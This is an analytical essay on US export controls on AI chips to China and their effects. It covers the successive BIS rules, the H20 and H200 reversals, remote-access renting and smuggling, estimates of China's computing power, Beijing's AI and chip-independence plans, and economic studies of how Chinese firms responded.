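Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, Google and a few others design most of the rest. Nearly all of these companies rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their best chips. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced kind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make almost all of it. A government with influence over these few firms can cut off most of a buyer's supply of AI chips, whereas nobody could have kept transputers out of India.

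Several of the firms are foreign, but American law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. This covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, also claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and it presumes that they all do. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal commentary, the rules cover virtually every such machine in the world, though many of the restrictions apply only to sales to named Chinese factories. The United States can apply these rules without the agreement among allies that CoCom needed.

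China can still make some AI chips. Its leading contract manufacturer, SMIC, reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 with older lithography machines, using several coarser exposures to make each fine pattern. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was well beyond what experts had thought possible. But SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, is much lower than TSMC's for equivalent chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

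### How chips differ from enriched uranium

Enriched uranium is also hard to make, but a bomb needs a fairly definite amount of it. About 42 kg enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one weapon, by the IAEA's measure. An AI programme has no equivalent fixed requirement for chips. CSIS puts the number needed to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 and says that a leading model could need millions by 2030. A country with fewer chips can train a weaker model, take longer to train it or serve fewer users, and extra chips are useful even to a country that already has many.

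This makes the earlier decision rule harder to apply, because *p* is the chance that a programme succeeds, and there is no single point at which an AI programme succeeds. A government with a fifth of its rival's chips will probably still get useful AI. Controls mainly reduce how much it gets for its money, and it will give up only if the AI it can still get is not worth the cost.

CSIS suggests that there is a rough threshold, which China would reach if it could gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American ones. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, which does not require equal arsenals. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips. But American companies were planning clusters several times larger, so the threshold keeps rising.

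AI chips also differ from highly enriched uranium in civilian demand. Few civilian users need the uranium, while companies use AI chips to recommend videos, answer customers and write software. An official inspecting a chip cannot tell whether it will be used for such work or to help design a weapon. BIS called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" in 2024 and listed benefits for health care and education. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose members lose sales to the controls, complained that one proposed system would cover a vast array of mainstream products regardless of their use (SIA, 2025).

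AI chips lose much of their relative value within a few years as faster ones appear, whereas enriched uranium lasts longer than any government. In January 2026 the Trump administration was defending new sales to China on the grounds that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Ageing helps the country imposing the controls, because a stockpile does not protect the buyer for long. But as chips get faster, a fixed performance limit eventually covers ordinary products, as happened with personal computers in the 1980s.

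Finally, an engineer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by paying for computing time, without any chip entering China. This remote access became one of the largest gaps in the American controls. Uranium can't be used remotely in this way, because a state has to possess it to make a bomb from it.

### The first two rules

In 2022, the US government ordered Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China. Nvidia said the reason was the risk that the Chinese military would use the chips, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Soon afterwards, on 7 October, the government issued a general rule restricting advanced chips, work on Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips in China, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and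 Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

The 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections. CSIS counts 790,000 of them in China's supply.

In October 2023, BIS removed the connection-speed test and set new limits based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. BIS also limited performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, so that companies could not avoid the rule by dividing a powerful chip into several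 small ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the new rules extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop buyers from sending chips on to China.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which met the new limits with a TPP of about 2,370 and sold well in China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that an H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on AI work. However, the H20 has very good memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Under the controls, China was still importing AI chips, but slower ones. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own products.

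### The diffusion rule

By the end of 2024 Chinese companies were renting large numbers of advanced chips abroad. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on technology policy, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of several cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

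In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into three tiers and set quotas for many of them. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which someone would need in order to copy it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 it was dropping the rule. It said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but nobody enforced it.

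The decision also made it possible for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy advanced chips outright. The Commerce Department issued guidance against this about a year later. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that data centres could keep using those chips.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

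The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and let sales resume in July. Its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, argued that if China could not buy American chips, it would make its own and might get ahead. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) contrasts this with the view of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, who said export controls "buy us critical time". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House panel on China, suggested letting China buy chips only slightly better than those it could mass-produce. In August, Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales to China.

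In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared the H200 for China, for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power, so its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. The text in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to US customers.

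Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, citing a House committee, records 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military, and together they account for more than 30 per cent of the approved chips.

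Few of the chips reached China. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips. Beijing had in effect blocked their import. By one recent estimate, China's computing power would have grown by about a fifth if all 879,000 had arrived.

### The remote-access rule

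Renting chips was mostly legal, or appeared to be. BIS had once advised that supplying computing capacity was a service and fell outside the export rules. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether this included renting. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered renting, which surprised many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

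On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule that covers renting expressly, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit works out as follows:

- One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder figure of 750 H100s or H200s.
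- Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.
- It would take about 5,000 H20s.

This limit is low for AI training. If the 25,000 chips used for GPT-4 were Nvidia A100s, as press reports said, their combined TPP was about 125 million, ten times the limit. The rule therefore also covers many data centres that only run finished models for large numbers of users.

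The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains how the rule is meant to prevent evasion. Data centres that operate together count as one, so an owner cannot split the chips between sites. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for approved companies.

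The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, which could cover much of ByteDance's business if officials interpret the exemption broadly. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so for now a Chinese company could rent chips there.

### What officials wanted the controls to do

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the aim of the early rules as restricting China's access to technology for military modernisation that threatened the United States and its allies. Military uses remain part of the argument, but politicians now talk at least as much about staying ahead of China. When six senators introduced a bill in December 2025 to block exports of more powerful chips to China, one of its sponsors, Chris Coons, said it would ensure that American companies built the most advanced models at home (Korea JoongAng Daily's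 *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025)). The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) likewise describes the purpose as keeping an edge over China.

In none of these statements does the United States demand that China give up its AI programme or offer to lift the controls if it does. The United States told Taiwan to dismantle a laboratory and Iran to remove centrifuges, and both could comply. China has no equivalent way to end the chip controls, so they give it no reason to stop its programme. The controls are a form of denial, and deterring the programme does not appear to have been an official aim.

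Denying China chips could still deter it if Beijing decided it could never catch up. CSIS comes close to this idea when it says the controls should make competing so expensive that improvised methods fail. But it expects the Chinese government to concentrate its chips and look for ways to train models with fewer of them rather than withdraw.

Hassett's argument for selling the H20 is the clearest attempt to influence a Chinese decision, though that decision was about chipmaking rather than AI. He wanted Chinese companies to keep buying from Nvidia so that they would have less reason to develop replacements. In the decision rule, cheap imports reduce *V*, the value of a domestic chip industry. But chips sold for this purpose also train Chinese models. Todd Young, a Republican senator, told Semafor that both arguments made sense to him and that the government needed a regular way to decide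 where to draw the line.

The US does try to deter the companies and countries that help China get around the rules. BIS has warned that it may blacklist offending firms and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These warnings resemble the threats against South Korea and Taiwan, because the targets depend heavily on American technology and can avoid the penalty by complying. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after officials expressed concern. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese companies after the new rule ended their right to clear certain chips themselves.

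### China's share of the world's compute

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, shipment data, satellite images and reports of smuggling. They often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power.

| Estimate | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for the end of 2025 | 4.6 million chips of all kinds | 14.3 million in the United States |
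| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 15% of world compute | about 70% in the United States |
| ChinaTalk | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 20 million worldwide |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | US lead of about 16 to 1 in training compute |

In *China's AI compute centers*, the consultant Tao (2025) reports the shares from Epoch AI, an American research group. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would be 9 to 24 per cent of the world total. The last estimate comes from a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, as reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

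Estimates of the American lead range from three to one to sixteen to one, partly because they measure different things. CSIS counts chips without adjusting for their computing power and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. Its Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, but by TPP, 1.9 million H20s equal only about 285,000 H100s. The sixteen-to-one figure compares only computing power for training. Even so, most of the evidence is consistent with a Chinese share of roughly 10 to 25 per cent.

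The controls are only one reason for the gap, because American companies also have far more money to spend. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips even without the controls.

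### Chinese chip production

Supply figures show the effect of the controls more directly. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI chips in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, 812,000. Moolenaar had cited a forecast of 200,000 for Huawei that year, but that forecast covered one model and assumed no growth in production.

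Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a version that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. CXMT's manufacturing difficulties are not entirely due to the controls, but without the controls Huawei could have bought more memory abroad.

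The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of their home market in 2026, up from 45 per cent. That would be a large change for Nvidia's business, but market share is a poor measure of China's computing power because it can rise when foreign chips disappear. TrendForce also expects Chinese shipments of high-end chips to grow by 83 per cent. If all Chinese suppliers grew that fast from their 2025 total of about 1.6 million, they would ship about 3 million in 2026, a million fewer than China received from all sources in 2025.

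### Smuggled and rented chips

Much of China's computing power comes from chips that US controls were supposed to keep from it. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of that power and remote access nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The institute puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would account for about 900,000.

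Smuggling is the harder of the two to measure because those involved hide it. Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons. If a server with eight H100-class chips cost $300,000, that sum would buy about 85,000 chips, less than a tenth of the institute's estimate. In that case, either the estimate is too high, or most of the smuggling used other routes or didn't show up in this comparison.

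Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in November that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group showed signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If he is right, the laboratories must have rented or smuggled the chips, but he published the finding as a social media post and it is too early to treat it as settled.

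Renting leaves better evidence because large data centres are hard to hide. The Institute for Progress thinks that remote access will supply a quarter of China's AI computing power at the end of 2026 and would have supplied a third a year later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at a fifth in November 2026, or a third of the computing power that China can use for its most advanced models, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. In April, before it built a new model, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third of China's total AI computing power, and the size of the change shows how uncertain these shares are.

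Smuggling and renting account for roughly 40 to 45 per cent of China's computing power. The rest comes from Chinese chips and legal imports, including the weaker Nvidia chips. If the controls look ineffective, this is largely because they did not cover renting and failed to stop smuggling, so we can infer less from their results about what a fully enforced ban would do.

Of the reversals, dropping the diffusion rule probably mattered most. Data centres in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data. That is more than half of the computing capacity China rents. The rule's quotas might have allowed some of this growth, and some of the sites were already under construction, so dropping the rule can't explain all of it. Licensing the H200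 caused the most argument but added very few chips, and Nvidia sold very few H20s to Chinese customers after sales resumed in July 2025.

During this period, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies had abroad.

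### Six months behind

80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models in 2026 score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Opponents of the controls can point out that this lag is short for a country with so few chips.

One reason for the short lag is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, which gives a laboratory some of the benefit of the computing power its rival used. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a second-hand summary on a financial news site, the Institute for Progress calculates that America's lead in training compute would put it about 13 months ahead without distillation, which closes about half of that gap. China denies American accusations that its companies distil foreign models on a large scale and in bad faith. Chinese engineers have also found ways to train good models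 with fewer chips.

The lag is a poor measure of what the controls have done. Chinese laboratories got this close partly by using rented and smuggled American chips, so the lag does not show how they would manage without them. There is also no comparable Chinese industry that could buy chips freely, so it is hard to say whether the lag without controls would have been three months or none. Test scores also do not measure how many people a company can serve, which depends on chips even if the model came from distillation.

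### What closing remote access could do

A rough calculation from the institute's forecast, made before the November rule, suggests that the rule could set China back by about seven months if it ended all chip rental. The forecast was that China would go from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, including an increase in rented chips from 1 million to 2.8 million. If the total grew at a steady percentage rate over those twelve months, it would pass 6 million after about five months. Without rented chips, China would have only 6 million at the end of 2027.

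| Share of rented compute that the rule stops | China's total at the end of 2027 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 million | None |
| Half | 7.4 million | About 3 months |
| All | 6.0 million | About 7 months |

These figures assume that China cannot replace the chips it loses. ChinaTalk uses a more detailed model, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips and runs to the end of 2028. It finds that the rule delays China by a little more than a month for every tenth of the rented computing power it stops, so the six months in the title of its analysis would require stopping about half. The largest uncertainty is how much of the rented supply the rule will reach. ChinaTalk also warns that a delay in computing power will probably delay model quality by less.

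Enforcement should be easier than it was against smuggling, because three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But middlemen could lease chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles. Many H200s are also reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland.

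Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the rule would slow the training of Tencent's models and delay updates. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may suffer more because they have no other large business to support them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS has not said what it will consider when deciding.

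## State AI programmes under the controls: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The US chip controls have limited China's computing power, but they don't appear to have changed what its government wants from AI. Chinese leaders have kept the main aims they had before October 2022 and put more money and political weight behind them. They have also rejected American chips that Washington was willing to sell. Russia, Iran and North Korea have continued AI work under much wider embargoes, though on a far smaller scale.

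### What Beijing wants from AI

China's government sets its priorities in five-year plans, which are now more guidance than orders for officials, banks and companies. The legislature approved the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English translation of it.

Economic growth gets more space in the plan than any other subject. Officials acknowledge weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population. Part of their response is the "AI+" programme, which aims to spread AI through factories, farms, power grids, schools and clinics. They want robots to take on dangerous work and jobs that employers struggle to fill.

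The same programme extends AI to policing and "cyberspace governance", which in China includes censorship. Officials also want AI to help with early warning and command decisions in security work. They plan stricter algorithm registration and more security assessments, since a chatbot can spread opinions the party forbids.

Public documents give less detail about military uses. The plan has chapters on modernising the armed forces and on integrating national strategies, which covers ties between civilian and military technology. Earlier statements were more explicit. In a 2019 white paper, the defence ministry expected "intelligent" warfare, with AI in weapons and command systems. In October 2022, Xi Jinping told the party congress to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent forces. He spoke nine days after the first general US chip rule, too soon for the rule to have prompted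 the policy.

The government also wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, and it wants high-performance Chinese AI chips and software to go with them. In the short run this goal conflicts with growth, because a company that has to use a weaker Chinese chip gets less computing for its money.

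### Plans before and after October 2022

All of these aims are older than the chip controls. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 that listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from 2015, set targets for replacing foreign components.

| | Before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (2017) | Spread AI through the whole economy (2026) |
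| Domestic control | Use AI to predict threats to social stability (2017) | Use AI in policing and internet control (2026) |
| Military | Prepare for "intelligent" warfare (2019) | Speed up unmanned and intelligent forces (October 2022) |
| Independence | Buy 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025 (2015) | Achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips (2026) |
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |

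The new plan changes the emphasis more than the aims. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the previous one, from 2021. Most of that increase is probably due to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two plans and made AI a priority for governments everywhere, rather than to export controls. The language on chips is easier to connect to the controls. Paul Triolo, another contributor, says the 2021 plan treated semiconductors as part of ordinary industrial upgrading, while the new one is much more explicit about bottlenecks and secure control of critical technologies.

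Spending also rose, but without a sharp break from the earlier trend. The third round of the national chip fund was 69 per cent larger than the second, which had been 47 per cent larger than the first. Because the Chinese economy also grew a great deal in those ten years, the increase was smaller as a share of GDP. Each of the first two rounds equalled about 0.2 per cent of a year's GDP, and the third about 0.26 per cent. The fund is only a rough measure of China's spending on AI, since local governments, state banks and companies also spend heavily on chips and AI, and the fund pays for many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

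The government changed its methods the most. In 2023 the Chinese Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. CSIS notes that Ding also runs the group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to bottleneck technologies, so one senior official can now settle disputes that used to pass from one ministry to another.

The government is also trying to get more out of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, attributes this to the controls. The plan extends a national network that sends computing work to underused data centres, and it restrains local governments that built data centres nobody needed. It also encourages organisations to use large cloud companies instead of their own scattered machines. Schaefer cites a Chinese estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28 per cent in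 China and 60 per cent in the United States. Scarcity gives officials more reason to reduce this waste, but they had reason to do so anyway. A related project to move computing to western provinces began in February 2022, eight months before the chip rule.

### Human-level AI or wide use

Observers disagree about whether China's leaders mainly want to put existing AI to wide use or are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

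CSIS treats the contest as a race to AGI, which strategic planners expect to give the winner a lasting advantage. Some Chinese evidence supports this view. The Politburo told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to general AI. In its new plan, the government wants researchers to explore pathways towards it and proposes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the kind of facility a leading laboratory would need. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create AGI.

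The writer Johanna Costigan, also in the DigiChina collection, thinks Beijing considers AGI worth researching but has not staked the country's future on it. The plan makes one modest reference to AGI, and the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which need not resemble a human mind. By contrast, the plan gives AI+ its own chapter, and the AI+ programme ranges from scientific research to care for the elderly. MLex's *China plans AI manufacturing drive spanning chips, open source* reports another plan, from August 2026, to drive AI innovation through industrial use.

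The published record supports Costigan's view, whereas CSIS bases its view largely on what a sensible Chinese planner would do. CSIS's best reply is that a government trying to overtake a stronger rival would hide the attempt, so its public plans may not reveal it. But such an attempt would need as many good chips as possible, and a government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected the winner to dominate, would be unlikely to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses.

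What the controls can achieve depends on what Beijing wants from AI. If it mainly wants AI in factories and government offices, models six months behind the best American ones will meet most of its needs. Controls then make the programme more expensive but are unlikely to make it look hopeless. They matter much more if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive lead, because a delay of a few months could decide who gets there first.

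### Making Chinese chips the cheaper choice

Charles Sun, a Yale researcher who contributed to the DigiChina collection, argues that the Chinese state rarely orders companies to use a particular chip and instead makes domestic chips cheaper. The finance ministry has proposed that buyers in public tenders treat domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when comparing bids. A Chinese product could then cost almost 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win on price. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips, which helps offset the chips' lower efficiency.

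Companies adjusted early. Zhipu, a leading AI developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished the plan, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design. Sun worries that the subsidies also commit these companies to a particular technical approach, which could turn out badly.

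The government is stricter with its own agencies. In January 2026, as it prepared to allow imports of the H200, it planned to bar the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using the chip, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews, a technology discussion site.

Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole supply chain, including chip-design software, according to CSIS. It also reportedly has a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine and was aiming for volume production in 2027. Outsiders can't easily check such reports, and a prototype may be years away from a reliable factory tool.

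### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

When President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for export to China in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings about whether to allow it into the country. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and why (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*).

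Beijing then changed course several times. In January customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter China. Later that month the government let the three companies buy more than 400,000 of the chips (The Business Times, *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*). By May the United States had licensed ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In August ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to Moon (2026), *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

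By early November about 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the previous quarter (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

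Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA reports that by late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that needed no special permission from Washington. One estimate is that all 879,000 chips Washington approved would have increased China's computing power by about a fifth. On that basis, the 600,000 in Hong Kong would add roughly 14 per cent, which Beijing is giving up, at least for now.

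China has several possible reasons to be wary of the H200. The American reversals on the H20 showed that any company relying on Nvidia could lose its supply at short notice. Officials also reportedly fear hidden vulnerabilities, because every H200 passes through American territory for testing before it reaches China. Each H200 a Chinese company installs is also a lost sale for Huawei or Cambricon.

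The details suggest that all three matter. A ban that covers the army and state companies but not private ones fits the security worry. The proposed ratio of Chinese chips looks more like protection for Chinese chipmakers. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should use Chinese chips to run them. Weaker chips are better suited to running models than to training them, so this rule would give Chinese manufacturers a large market while doing the least damage to the country's best models.

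Beijing's refusal is a problem for Kevin Hassett's argument that access to American chips would weaken China's reason to make its own. Beijing seems to have accepted that reasoning and kept the chips out to preserve the incentive. Chinese officials had already concluded from years of controls and reversals that a domestic chip industry was worth having. One offer to sell did not change their minds, particularly as the same president or a later one could withdraw it.

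The controls may still be harming China even though it declines what it is allowed to buy. A government may accept a shortage now for a secure supply later, and in this case the shortage falls mostly on private companies. Beijing also causes part of the shortage itself, as the Soviet government did when it banned Western components from its computers. Any estimate of the harm the controls have done to China since the end of 2025 has to exclude that part.

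The refusal also did less harm than it appeared to. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the H200s each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing therefore objected more to American chips in Chinese data centres than to Chinese companies using them in Malaysia. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 closes much of that route. If Beijing now lets in the chips from Hong Kong, that will suggest it could do without them only while its companies could rent abroad. If it still keeps them out, independence matters more to it than even this episode has shown.

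### How Chinese firms responded

Economists have measured how Chinese firms reacted to American restrictions, though much of this work concerns rules older or broader than those on AI chips. The cleanest comparison is in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. It compares firms affected by the rule with firms whose imports narrowly escaped it, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways. The affected firms imported much less of the controlled goods. Relative to the other group, their research spending rose by 49 per cent, their patents by 41 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30 per cent. They took out 65 per cent more patents in related technologies and 42 per cent more on other subjects.

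This is good evidence that export controls can push firms into research, but weaker evidence about whether the firms ended up better off. They were spending money to replace goods they could previously buy, and a patent doesn't show that the replacement works as well. An AI chip is also much harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list, because making one requires equipment that the United States also controls.

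Studies of firms on Washington's trade blacklist have produced conflicting results. Some economists find that these firms produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they lost American research partners, and that firms with many patents suffered less. Others find that blacklisted firms and their suppliers spent more on research and patented more. Both could be right if the controls hurt firms that had relied on American partners and spurred those able to work alone. Washington also tends to blacklist strong firms in strategic industries, so it is hard to find similar firms to compare them with.

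*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares whole fields of technology before and after American restrictions. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to unrestricted ones, with no comparable fall among Chinese or other foreign applicants. A firm has little reason to patent an invention in a market where it can't sell it. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States.

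Chinese firms under export controls also quickly found new suppliers at home and bought more from companies outside the United States, many of them in allied countries, according to a study summarised by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The average American supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Because companies in allied countries gained from the American controls, their governments have less reason to join in. Switching suppliers is harder for AI chips, because the American rules also apply to most foreign manufacturers.

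*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question of AI itself. It examines whether the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The researchers looked at activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Three were export rules and one was a law subsidising American chip factories. After the events, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American developers.

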